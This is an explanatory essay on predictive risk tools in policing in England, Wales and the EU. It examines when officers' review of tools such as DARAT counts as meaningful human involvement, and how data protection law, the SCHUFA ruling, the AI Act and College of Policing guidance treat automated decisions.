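# Predictive Risk Tools in Policing: Advisory Use, Automated Decisions and the Line Between Them

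## What predictive risk tools do and what "advisory" means

A predictive risk tool is software, or a scored questionnaire, that estimates how likely a future event is for a particular person, case or vehicle. Police forces in several countries use such tools when they decide whom to detain, which victims to protect or which cars to stop. Lawyers call it profiling when software automatically processes personal data to predict something about a person. Forces usually describe their use of the tools as advisory, or as decision support, meaning that the tool supplies one input and an officer makes the decision. An automated decision, by contrast, is one a system makes without meaningful human involvement, though the exact legal test varies by jurisdiction.

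Grading domestic abuse cases is an ordinary example. In England and Wales, an officer who attends a domestic abuse call often works through DASH, a set of 27 questions about the incident and the people in it. A supervising officer later reviews the case and finalises a risk grade of standard, medium or high. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police planned for their Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT) to show the supervisor its own grade on screen at that point, with information about how the model produced it. In a description published while DARAT was still in development and no officer was yet using it for decisions, the forces called it an assistant to human decision making.

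Suppose a supervisor is leaning towards medium, sees that DARAT's grade is high, and enters high. The supervisor made the decision in the sense that they entered the grade and will have to answer for it, but without DARAT's grade they might have entered medium. The forces are inconsistent about who decides. They write that the decision will be a human one, and in the next sentence they discuss how much evidence an officer would need to "override the decision of the model".

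### What the tools predict, and how

Some tools estimate whether a person under arrest will offend again. Others estimate whether a victim will be attacked again or whether a child is at risk of sexual exploitation. Tools that flag vehicles for suspicious travel are slightly different because they estimate what a driver may be doing now.

Most of these tools are either weighted questionnaires or machine-learning models. With a weighted questionnaire, an official answers fixed questions, and each answer adds points to a total. OASys, which the probation service in England and Wales uses, works roughly like this, with most answers worth 0, 1 or 2. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that checklists that weight every item equally perform notably worse on average than those with weights derived from data.

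DASH fits awkwardly among these tools. Its designers meant it to structure a conversation between officer and victim, not to forecast anything. But its grade determines who is referred to a multi-agency conference, where several services coordinate help for high-risk victims. Victims with lower grades typically get little or no specialist follow-up. Kent and colleagues conclude that DASH works as a predictive instrument whatever its designers intended, which seems right.

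To build a machine-learning model, developers gather past cases whose outcomes they know, label each one with its outcome, and run an algorithm that builds a rule linking the features of a case to its label. They then apply the rule to new cases. For an early version of DARAT, the developers took domestic abuse incidents from March 2017 to March 2020, added two years of police records on the people involved (earlier incidents, weapons, missing-person reports, previous DASH answers), and looked at what the police recorded over the following twelve months. The model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of simple tests, such as whether the suspect has an earlier violent offence, and is built from a different random portion of the data. The model combines the trees' results into one classification.

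An officer can check a questionnaire's total by hand, but nobody can check a random forest's output that way. Publishing the source code doesn't help much, because each variable's influence is spread across all the trees.

Either kind of tool can use the same information. In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, Grogger, Ivandic and Kirchmaier (2020) found that conventional DASH-based predictions were less accurate than a rule based only on the overall rate of repeat violence. A random forest that used the same DASH answers did better, assuming that missing a violent case is worse than raising a false alarm.

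Two limits apply to both kinds. The first is that a tool can only forecast what somebody records. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, object to developers who use arrests as a stand-in for crimes and then describe the result as a prediction of offending. Such tools would be more accurately called arrest predictors. The second limit is that the output describes a group. "High risk" means that people with similar records have often gone on to offend. Babuta and Oswald, in *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, a briefing paper for the London think tank RUSI, stress that a tool can be fairly accurate across a population and still be very uncertain about the person in custody.

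### Scores, thresholds and errors

A risk score is the number a tool produces, and a risk level is the band that number falls into, such as low, medium or high. A threshold is the score above which a case gets a flag, a review or another response. Thresholds are convenient for a busy force but somewhat arbitrary. Kent and colleagues give the example of one person who scores 29 and counts as low risk and another who scores 30 and counts as medium, though the two hardly differ.

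Moving a threshold changes which mistakes the tool makes. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the predicted event happens. Recall is the share of cases with the event that were flagged. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 domestic abuse cases, and violence recurs within a year in 100 of them.

| Threshold | Cases flagged | Flagged, and violence recurs | Violence recurs, no flag | Precision | Recall |
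|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 75 | 25 | 25% | 75% |
| 60 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 50% | 40% |

With the threshold at 30, the force catches most of the future violence, but three in four of its flags are false alarms. With the threshold at 60, half the flags are right, but 60 victims of later violence get no flag. Calculation alone can't settle which threshold is better, because that depends on what a flag leads to. A false alarm that brings an extra safeguarding visit takes some officer time and perhaps causes some embarrassment, whereas one that keeps someone in custody deprives that person of their liberty.

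### Four ways an output enters a decision

A human in the loop is a person who takes part somewhere between a system's output and the action that follows. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) distinguishes systems that only offer analysis from systems whose recommendations need human approval before anything happens, but uses the term for both. It helps to divide police tools further by how their output arrives.

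The weakest form is display, where the score appears beside the other material on the case and the officer has to form a view and enter it. DARAT would work this way if the supervisor could choose any grade on equal terms, and there would then be no grade unless the supervisor chose one.

The forces, though, thought an officer would probably need stronger evidence to go below DARAT's grade than to go above it. For a supervisor who wants to lower the grade, DARAT's output would then be a default, which stands unless someone has grounds to change it. A plainer example is the software that suggests a security category for prisoners in England and Wales. Staff review the suggestion and can change it, but their task has narrowed from choosing a category to deciding whether there is a reason to depart from the suggested one. Finding a reason can be hard. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation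 of Algorithmic Tools Deployed in the Criminal Justice System* (2022), a survey of UK tools, points out that the suggestion depends on intelligence reports that staff cannot easily verify.

A tool can filter cases before an official sees them. Hampshire and Thames Valley also wanted DARAT to pick out perpetrators who pose a serial risk and send their cases to multi-agency conferences. The professionals at a conference would be free to decide what to do about the cases they received, but they would have no say over cases that never reached them. The Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics proposed another filter in a 2025 policy brief, *Domestic abuse*. A machine-learning model would screen cases by criminal history, and a more sensitive assessment would then separate the true high-risk cases from the false alarms. If only flagged cases go forward, the second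 assessment can improve precision but not recall. In the invented example, with the threshold at 30, the 25 unflagged victims would never reach the second assessment.

An output can also trigger an action that goes ahead unless someone stops it. For example, a force could connect the high grade directly to the conference referral and give supervisors an hour to cancel. A supervisor could still stop the referral, but on a busy night the hour would pass, the referral would go out, and the log would look the same as if a supervisor had read the file and agreed. If the system required approval first, a supervisor's inattention would delay the referral instead of letting it through.

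So "a human decides" can be true in all four arrangements, whether the person writes the answer, corrects it, chooses among preselected cases or can only cancel the tool's decision. In law, meaningful involvement means roughly that the person must actually weigh the case and be able to change the outcome. The arrangement alone doesn't settle whether this happens, because a supervisor who is free to choose any grade can still copy the one on the screen every time, and a supervisor who can only cancel can read every file.

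### Override and automation bias

An override is an official's decision to depart from the tool's score, level or recommendation. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's output. On its own, the agreement rate is a poor test of whether officers are using their own judgment, though people often use it as one. If officers match the tool in 95% of cases, the tool may be good, most cases may be easy, or the officers may have stopped assessing cases themselves.

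That last possibility is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop checking, when they would have judged differently without it. But an officer who sees a score, goes back to the file and finds a warning sign they had missed has changed their mind for a good reason.

One police officer whom Babuta and Oswald interviewed said that colleagues often disagreed with the algorithm, welcomed this, and thought the danger would come when they stopped challenging it. Another remarked that "professional judgement might just be another word for bias". Hampshire and Thames Valley Police include both fears in their risk register for DARAT, which lists officers overriding the model regardless of the evidence and officers relying on it when they should have overridden it. For both risks, the forces give an identically worded remedy of good training on what the model does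 well and what data went into it. Training may well help, but it has to make some officers rely on the score more and others less, and the forces don't explain how one course would do both.

Kent and colleagues offer a more usable rule, which is that officers should override the tool only for circumstances it does not capture, such as a gang actively targeting the person, and should write down why. An officer who raises a grade because of a criminal record already in the model is counting the record twice.

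### Why forces want the tools, and why they call them advisory

Caseload is the obvious reason for using these tools. Hampshire and Thames Valley each deal with tens of thousands of domestic incidents a year. Babuta and Oswald link the wider demand for data-driven priorities to the fall in police resources after 2010, which came as forces were taking on more preventive work. University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026) describes "gut policing" as fast pattern recognition that officers build up over years of real incidents. This experience helps, but no officer can read hundreds of linked records before the end of a shift.

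The stronger argument is about missed warnings. CEP reports on 16,203 domestic abuse cases that included 1,917 repeat attacks. In 1,702 of those attacks, the DASH assessment had not graded the perpetrator as high risk, so recall was about 11%. This figure may slightly understate police performance, because a high-risk grade brings protection, which can prevent the repeat attack that would have confirmed the prediction. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, adjusted for that problem and still found that officers predicted badly, in some cases worse than chance. They also found that using information from outside the questionnaire improved the predictions of better officers but worsened those of weaker ones, which complicates the case for a single policy on discretion.

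Human grading is inconsistent as well. Inspectors cited by CEP found that some forces graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk and others more than 80%. The underlying danger is unlikely to differ that much between forces. Better structure can help even without machine learning. In a pilot of DARA, a newer questionnaire from the College of Policing, the proportion of officers who reached the same risk decision as a domestic abuse expert rose by 38%.

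Kent and colleagues, two of whom worked on DARAT, conclude from this that an imperfect tool is often better than none. They cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which tools generally predicted better than unaided judgement. The tools' accuracy is still limited. Burghart's *Risk assessment at the policing stage* summarises a review of 29 studies of tools that police use. Given one person who reoffends and one who does not, the tools gave the reoffender the higher score about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For violence between partners, the figure was 64%. Studies by a tool's own developers reported notably better results than independent studies. This matters for DARAT because the claim that its early version classified cases correctly about 20 percentage points more often than DASH comes from its developers.

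Because these tools are wrong this often, forces have good reason to keep an officer in charge. The law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a person must be accountable for a detention or a failure to protect. Public trust matters too, and the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for policing, has firmly denied that it lets police delegate sensitive decisions to machines. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* states that officers always use such tools alongside professional judgement, training and their own observation of the scene.

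The promise is reasonable, but it depends on what the officer can do with the output. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools Deployed in the Criminal Justice System* argues that advisory status has value only where practitioners can effectively verify or challenge the tool's output, and that often they can't. They usually didn't choose the tool either.

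## When the law treats a police decision as automated

In the UK and the EU, people have extra rights against a serious decision in which no human took a meaningful part, and in the EU a police force can make such a decision only if a law authorises it. If an officer takes a meaningful part, those rules don't apply, and only the ordinary law on police powers and personal data does. Forces therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to call a tool advisory and say that an officer decides.

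LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and can also be a duty under data protection law. The duty can arise, for instance, when someone exercises a right to have a person look at an automated decision again.

### The UK rules since February 2026

Most organisations in the UK must follow the UK GDPR, the general data protection law, but police forces mostly follow Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which applies instead when they process personal data for a law enforcement purpose. Katz (2026), a government whip in the House of Lords, explained this in the letter *Crime and Policing Bill* to a peer who had asked how forces train officers in Article 22 of the UK GDPR.

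Parliament rewrote both sets of rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions for law enforcement, sections 50A to 50D, came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They apply only to a "significant decision", one with an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect. Keeping someone in a cell plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether putting someone on a list that brings extra police visits does.

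Under *Chapter III Rights of the data subject* of the UK GDPR, any legal effect is enough, good or bad. Under Part 3, the effect must be "adverse" for the person concerned, and a domestic abuse grade concerns at least two people. A high grade may be adverse for the suspect and helpful to the victim. The reverse may be true of a standard grade, and a victim who gets no specialist follow-up could argue that the grade was a significant decision about her, a point the statute doesn't settle.

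Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a significant decision counts as solely automated when no human had a meaningful part in it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. Risk scores are profiling almost by definition, so heavy reliance on one counts towards finding that a decision was automated, though it doesn't automatically make it so. An officer who had only the score to go on would find it harder to show meaningful involvement than one who also had a witness statement and had spent an hour with the suspect.

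Section 50D lets ministers change the test by making regulations, which both Houses must approve. These may specify that a given kind of case does or does not count as having meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to decide whether a supervisor's click is enough.

Under the old section 49, in *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018), a force could take a decision that counted as automated only if a law required or authorised it. The 2025 Act's largest change was to generally allow these decisions without such a law.

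| | Before 5 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated significant decisions | Banned unless a law required or authorised them | Allowed, with extra conditions for sensitive data |
| Telling the person | Written notice as soon as reasonably practicable | Information about the decision |
| Challenging the decision | One month to ask for reconsideration or a fresh decision | Rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
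| Exemption from these safeguards | None in these sections | Five public-interest reasons, provided a human reconsiders the decision |

The extra conditions apply when a decision rests even partly on "sensitive processing". This covers data on race, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexuality, along with genetic data and biometric data that identifies someone. A force then needs either the person's explicit consent for all the data behind the decision or a law that requires or authorises the decision. The list does not include criminal records or postcodes, so a tool that works only from arrests and incident logs can fall outside the stricter rule. A tool that uses DASH answers might be covered, because DASH includes questions about mental health.

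Civil liberties groups objected to the change in advance. Twenty-six organisations and five academics warned ministers in a joint letter, EFF's *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), that ordinary data can stand in for protected characteristics, as a postcode can for race. They also expected forces to read "authorised by law" very broadly, and pointed to seven forces that had relied on common law and a patchwork of older statutes to use live facial recognition.

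The letter's signatories overstated the effect of exemptions such as public security when they wrote that safeguards would be "completely disregarded" if a force invoked one. Under the Act as passed, a force that relies on an exemption must still reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This safeguard is real but weak, because the decision may already have taken effect, and a person who was never told about it can't correct a mistake in the file. The government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, describes the permitted reasons for an exemption as limited, but one of them is avoiding prejudice to the prevention or detection of crime, which is much of what police do.

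### What the regulator counts as meaningful

With so little in the statute, much depends on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its most detailed account of automated decision-making (ADM) is a draft, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO published it on 31 March 2026 and closed the consultation on 29 May. It planned a final version for "Winter 2026", and on 13 November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

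The ICO wrote its draft guidance for the UK GDPR, which mostly doesn't cover police forces, although its summary for law enforcement agencies, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), now directs them to the draft. The ICO page that does cover them, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, carried a notice that it was under review and in July 2026 still set out the repealed ban. None of the three items on the ICO's list of planned law enforcement updates that month was about automated decisions. The draft is still the best guide to how the regulator would judge a police case, because the statutory wording on human involvement is the same in the UK GDPR and the law enforcement regime.

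According to the draft, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

This applies to every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the human took part. The older police page is shorter but in one respect more demanding, because it says the reviewer should analyse the decision carefully and consider "all the available input and output data", and it rules out a "token review".

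A referral might go out after an hour unless a supervisor cancels it. Under these criteria, the decision is automated if the supervisor never opened the file, because no human took part before it had its effect. The supervisor's power to cancel doesn't change this, because the ICO's concern is whether someone used their discretion.

Tools that filter cases are harder to classify, and probably more important. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft, gives the example of hospital software that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The risk prediction is profiling, and using it to triage patients without meaningful human involvement is an automated decision, even though doctors presumably treat the patients afterwards. The ICO warns that an organisation which misidentifies the decision can easily look for human involvement in the wrong place. A force that screens domestic abuse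 cases by score could make this mistake by pointing to the professionals who discuss each flagged case, even though software closed the cases of victims who scored below the threshold.

If a tool evaluates people, a force has weak grounds for saying it makes no decision because humans chose the threshold, wherever they set it. The ICO does accept that a system which merely applies a rule set by humans isn't making a decision, and gives the example of a shop that has decided which payment cards to take. The shop's system only has to check whether a card is on the list. A risk tool has to evaluate a person before anyone can compare the result with a threshold, and the ICO treats that kind of evaluation as a decision when a lettings platform uses it to turn away a tenant.

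The training criterion is hard to apply to machine-learning tools. If "understand the system's logic" means following the calculation, no officer could qualify, because nobody can trace a random forest's output by hand. The ICO presumably means something looser, such as knowing what data went in and how often the tool is wrong. The ICO concedes in its draft that reviewers may find profiling hard to explain or challenge.

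Its example of adequate involvement is also easier than most police cases. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager is checking something that has already happened and can ask the employee about it. A custody officer looking at a risk level is dealing with a prediction, which nobody can check in time to inform the decision.

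The ICO's police page describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. This is probably true of decisions that involve no officer at all. But decisions that receive only a token review also count as automated, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Judging how rare automated police decisions are therefore requires knowing what officers do with the scores.

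### Law that applies whoever decides

A force that passes the involvement test must still comply with other law. Under English public law, the person to whom Parliament gave a power must generally exercise it themselves. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that if a computer appears to have taken the decision, a court might find unlawful delegation. Yeung and Harkens add human rights law and the public sector equality duty, and argue that developers' technical choices can breach these duties before any officer sees a score.

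The Dutch system SyRI was a decision-support tool that flagged people for possible welfare fraud, and officials investigated the people it flagged. A court in The Hague still ruled in 2020 that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life.

### The EU directive and the SCHUFA ruling

Police in the EU work under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each member state must write into its own law. Article 11 is close to the rule the UK gave up. Member states must prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state can make exceptions by law, but that law must contain safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. These decisions may use sensitive data only with suitable protective measures, and the directive bans outright any profiling that discriminates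 on the basis of sensitive data.

Article 11 does not define "solely". The closest authority comes from consumer credit. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. It argued that it only supplied scores and the lender made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the GDPR's rule on automated decisions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The score need not lead to a refusal automatically, as Mondaq's *CJEU decides on use of automatically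 generated scoring values* explains. The German court had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse loans in almost all cases.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

SCHUFA interprets the GDPR, which does not govern police work of this kind. There is still a good case for extending its reasoning to police tools, because Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive uses nearly the same words as the GDPR and the harm from a police score can be far worse than a refused loan. If officers almost always detain people whom a tool grades as high risk, there seems little reason to treat the grade differently from a credit score.

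The gap that troubled the Court is often smaller in policing, though. A force that builds and runs its own tool controls both the score and the decision, so a person can challenge the two together. The gap reappears when the score comes from a contractor or a different agency. Officers may also have information that the tool lacks, while a bank clerk handling an online application usually does not. The phrase "draws strongly" is also vague, and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions would not prove that officers draw strongly on the scores.

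The Court of Justice's earlier ruling in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), on the screening of airline passenger records, is closer to police work. The Court accepted automated flags on the basis that an official reviews each match individually, and it required states to give those officials clear criteria. This suggests the Court would expect real review of a police score, even if it never applied SCHUFA to such scores.

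SCHUFA was decided after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it. Parliament has since written its own test. The ICO reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning in its hospital example.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tools themselves. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The recitals, which explain the legislators' reasons, list nationality, number of children, debt and type of car among the characteristics that can't justify such a prediction on their own. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

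Software that uses residents' debts and addresses to rank them by how likely they are to commit crimes is illegal, while software that helps a detective assess a suspect whom a camera recorded at a burglary is allowed. A tool that predicts whether an arrested person will reoffend is harder to classify. Facts link the person to a crime, but the exception concerns involvement in a crime that has already happened, and the tool predicts a future one.

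The Act lists reoffending tools that do not rely solely on profiling as "high-risk" systems, which are legal but regulated, so legislators evidently expected some of them to remain in use. Tools that predict who will become a victim are on the same list. It is less certain what must be added to profiling to make a reoffending tool lawful. The obvious candidate is an officer's own findings about the case. If the Act does require those, a force whose officers merely confirm scores is taking a legal risk. Simple questionnaires may avoid this question, since a points table that people wrote by hand probably isn't an AI system under the Act.

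Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

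The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

### Loomis and the score that is not determinative

American courts have treated this as a question of constitutional rights. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that the company denied him due process by keeping its method secret.

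The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score as long as it does not determine the sentence, and that they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score must carry written warnings, including one that the score is based on group data.

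Loomis is about sentencing, and it doesn't bind police or courts outside Wisconsin. Its test is also easy to pass. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and no one else could verify that.

### Thirty seconds in custody

Suppose police have charged a man with assault, and a custody officer must either release him on bail or hold him for court in the morning. A tool rates him a high risk for further violence. The screen has a Confirm button and a Change button, and Change requires a written reason. The officer presses Confirm after thirty seconds, and the man spends the night in a cell.

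In England, Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies, and a night in a cell is a significant decision. The officer had the authority to choose differently and acted before the decision took effect. Whether she took a meaningful part depends on what she did before the grade appeared. If she had already read the file, spoken to the man and concluded that he was dangerous, thirty seconds was enough. If she had just come on shift and the grade was the first thing she learned about him, she can't have considered the facts behind it, and the decision was probably automated. The log would show the same click in both cases, which is why the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants a record of how the human took part.

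An automated decision would not necessarily breach Part 3. The force would have to give the man information and a chance to contest the decision, and it would need consent or legal authority if the tool had used health data. He may have a better argument under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which generally requires a custody officer who refuses bail after charge to have reasonable grounds for believing that a listed condition applies, such as a risk of further offences. An officer who formed no belief of her own would struggle to meet that test.

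In an EU country, the officer who relied on the grade alone would expose her force to greater legal risk. National law under Article 11 would prohibit the detention decision unless a statute authorised automated decisions of that kind and provided safeguards. The man's lawyer could also cite SCHUFA to argue that the grade was itself the decision because officers at that station nearly always follow it. That argument depends more on the station's usual practice than on the thirty seconds she took, so it might be available even if she had read the file. It would be much weaker if she had made up her mind before seeing the grade.

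The AI Act's ban might not apply, since evidence already links the man to an assault, but the tool predicts a future offence, so a court could decide that it does. Once Article 14 applies, the design of the screen matters too. The officer can reverse the grade, as the Act requires, but she has to make an effort only if she selects Change. A developer would have to explain how that design helps a tired officer stay alert to automation bias.

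## What police guidance in England and Wales requires

The statute does not define "meaningful" involvement and the regulator's guidance is unfinished, so police forces in England and Wales get most of their practical instructions from within policing, mainly from the College of Policing, the professional body that sets standards for officers and staff. In June 2025 the College published two pieces of Authorised Professional Practice (APP), its official guidance, on data-driven technologies and on data ethics. It also issued advice on building AI tools. The launch notice, *AI guidance and Authorised Professional Practice (APP) on Data Ethics*, describes the technologies as ones that "assist decision-making".

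### What the College means by a human in the loop

The College of Policing's *Introduction* (2025), which opens the detailed guidance on data-driven technologies, defines human in the loop as the process of "combining machine and human intelligence to inform decision making". This process only informs the decision, which somebody or something else might make. The definition therefore covers both a supervisor who chooses a domestic abuse grade and an analyst who tidies a list of high scorers before software sends it on.

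The College of Policing's *Data ethics principles* (2025) is firmer, requiring a human to make the final decision whenever that decision risks affecting individuals, groups or communities. But the next sentence says that the human in the loop "makes the decision advised by the technology". The College presumably means that the technology advises and the human decides, but the words would equally describe an officer who always follows the technology's advice, such as a supervisor who copies DARAT's grade every time.

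The word "final" is also a problem, because a tool that screens cases can settle some of them before any official sees them. The College doesn't tell forces how to identify the decision, so they could easily make the mistake the ICO warns about and look for human involvement in the wrong place.

The College of Policing's *Appendix* (2025) includes a question about what safeguards ensure that individuals "retain ultimate accountability" for decisions based on data analysis. This is worth asking, but a person can be accountable for a decision without controlling it, as when a supervisor enters a grade without opening the file.

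The College says each project should have a data governance policy that names whoever authorises the technology and, "where appropriate", gives the role of the human in the loop. An auditor could then at least find out whose job it was to check the output. For facial recognition, the policy should also state the similarity threshold and the reasons for it. The College does not list the same requirement for risk score thresholds, although changing one also changes whom the police act on.

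### From proposal to daily use

The College of Policing divides a project into three stages, called engage, evolve and embed. The first covers the problem, the public and the law. The second covers design, validation and training, and the third covers testing, launch and monitoring. How much of this a force must do depends on the tool's likely impact, and *Data-driven technologies* (2025) says some of it won't be relevant to small, low-risk projects. A tool that influences detention or victim protection should clearly go through all of it. The guidance doesn't cover covert use.

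On 29 May 2026, almost four months after the new rules on automated decisions took effect, the College of Policing's *Engage* (2025) still told forces to comply with the old rules in sections 49 and 50 of the Data Protection Act 2018. This error was fairly harmless in one respect, because a force that followed the advice would probably have been more cautious than the law required. The more serious weakness is that the College addresses this advice to people developing a technology "that automates decision making". A project lead who has already labelled a tool advisory has no reason to read it, and so may never ask whether officers' involvement will be meaningful.

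The College goes further than the statute on explanation, because it wants to protect people even when a technology only informed the decision. They should be told that the force used it, see the data points used in their case, and be able to challenge the result's accuracy, relevance or fairness. If a force did all this, the line between advisory and automated use would matter much less to the person affected. But a force couldn't show the suspect all the data in every domestic abuse case, because it might include what the victim told the police.

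Under the College of Policing's *Evolve* (2025), the human in the loop should be trained in the technology's limitations, how it arrives at "its recommended course of action", and how to recognise and deal with inaccuracy or bias. These topics mostly concern faults in the tool. Automation bias is a fault in how people use a tool, so it would have to come under the "other risks" that the College leaves forces to identify. The College also tells forces to retest a purchased system on their own data rather than rely on the supplier's figures. This is sensible because tools tend to look much better in their developers' own studies.

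Before launch, a force should test the tool on historical data and then in a real operational setting. The College of Policing's *Embed* (2025) sets a fairly demanding standard by asking that the tool work better than existing approaches or give the police a new capability. Evaluation should cover the tool's accuracy, the process around it and the eventual outcomes. After launch, a named person should be senior enough to halt the tool if serious problems appear. The College doesn't specifically ask forces to count how often officers depart from the tool's output, so a force could do all of this without that count.

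### Whether a force can act on the scores

*Scoping, risk and commissioning*, part of the College of Policing's advice on AI tools, asks forces that are introducing a fast, accurate risk assessment tool whether they have the capacity to act on "the increased pace and volume of assessments". The question appears in a list of costs, next to data infrastructure and cloud hosting.

The College seems to have in mind what happens after an assessment, such as safeguarding visits and referrals. If a tool doubles the number of high-risk cases and the number of specialist staff stays the same, each victim gets less help or some get none. The force may then raise the threshold until staff can handle the number of cases flagged. That can be reasonable, but staffing then helps determine who counts as high risk.

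The question applies equally to the reviewer. Suppose a supervisor has four hours per shift to review grades. That allows ten minutes each for 24 cases, but only four minutes each if a new tool sends 60. The supervisor has the same authority as before, and the force can still say that a human makes every decision, but the supervisor has less time to read each file and find a reason to disagree.

The College lists the human in the loop as a separate cost, which is better than assuming that existing staff will absorb the work. But this gives a project lead who needs to show value for money a reason to keep that cost low. Some of the savings that make a tool attractive may then come from shortening the human review, and the tool is advisory only because of that review.

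### ALGO-CARE and the 2021 guidance

Earlier guidance treated advisory status as something for a force to check. *ALGOCARE* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) gave forces a framework for deciding whether to deploy an algorithmic assessment tool. The framework, usually written ALGO-CARE, grew out of work on Durham Constabulary's custody tool. Its name stands for eight factors: advisory, lawful, granular, ownership, challengeable, accurate, responsible and explainable.

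Most of the other factors affect whether a tool can be advisory in practice:

- **Explainable and accurate.** An officer can't weigh a grade without some idea of how the tool produced it and how often such grades are wrong.
- **Granular.** If a tool treats everyone with a past arrest for violence alike, the officer needs to know this in order to add what is different about the person in front of them.
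- **Ownership.** Oswald and colleagues want contracts with suppliers to require disclosure of an algorithm's workings in a form that would help an investigation. A force that can't inspect its tool will struggle to tell officers when to distrust it.
- **Challengeable.** A challenge from the person affected can expose an error that the officer and the tool share, such as an arrest recorded against the wrong name.

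Lawfulness and responsibility matter whoever decides, so they do less to separate advice from automation.

Two parts of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) endorsed ALGO-CARE, and a review in September 2021 found it still current. The following month, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Ethical Decision-Making Guidance for Police Use of Data Analytics* (2021) recommended ALGO-CARE to forces considering machine learning. The Centre, a UK government advisory body, also wrote its own questions for each stage of a project. At the design stage, the senior person responsible must say whether the force intends the tool to automate decisions or to inform the decisions of officers and staff.

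That presents the right choice to someone with authority. But the answer describes an intention before any officer has used the tool, so even an honest one can't show how a busy supervisor will behave two years later.

The Centre also suggested that an accurate tool that is hard to explain may be a better choice than a clearer one that performs worse. The argument has merit in domestic abuse cases, where a missed warning can lead to a death, and the Centre asks forces to consider whether it might be unethical to leave better analytics unused. But officers have less information to go on when they think a hard-to-explain tool is wrong, so a force that chooses one should be slower to rely on their review as a safeguard.

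The College of Policing based its 2025 project diagram on the Centre's, but its *Data ethics* (2025) leaves ALGO-CARE off the list of documents that officers should take into account. The list does include the NPCC's covenant on AI, a set of principles for forces. The NPCC has since added an AI Playbook and, in 2025, a Responsible AI Checklist. techUK, which represents technology companies, counts the covenant and the checklist among the "strong governance frameworks" already in place. These documents show that chief constables accept limits on how they use AI, but the chiefs made these commitments to themselves, and a person in custody can't sue a force for breaking one.

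### What binds a force, and who checks

Most of the College's instructions use "should", and those that use "must" usually restate a legal duty. The Data Protection Act 2018, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 bind every force. The Court of Appeal applied the equality duty to police technology in *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition in South Wales. The College explains that forces must take all reasonable steps to make sure their methods don't discriminate unfairly, and can't wait for someone to complain.

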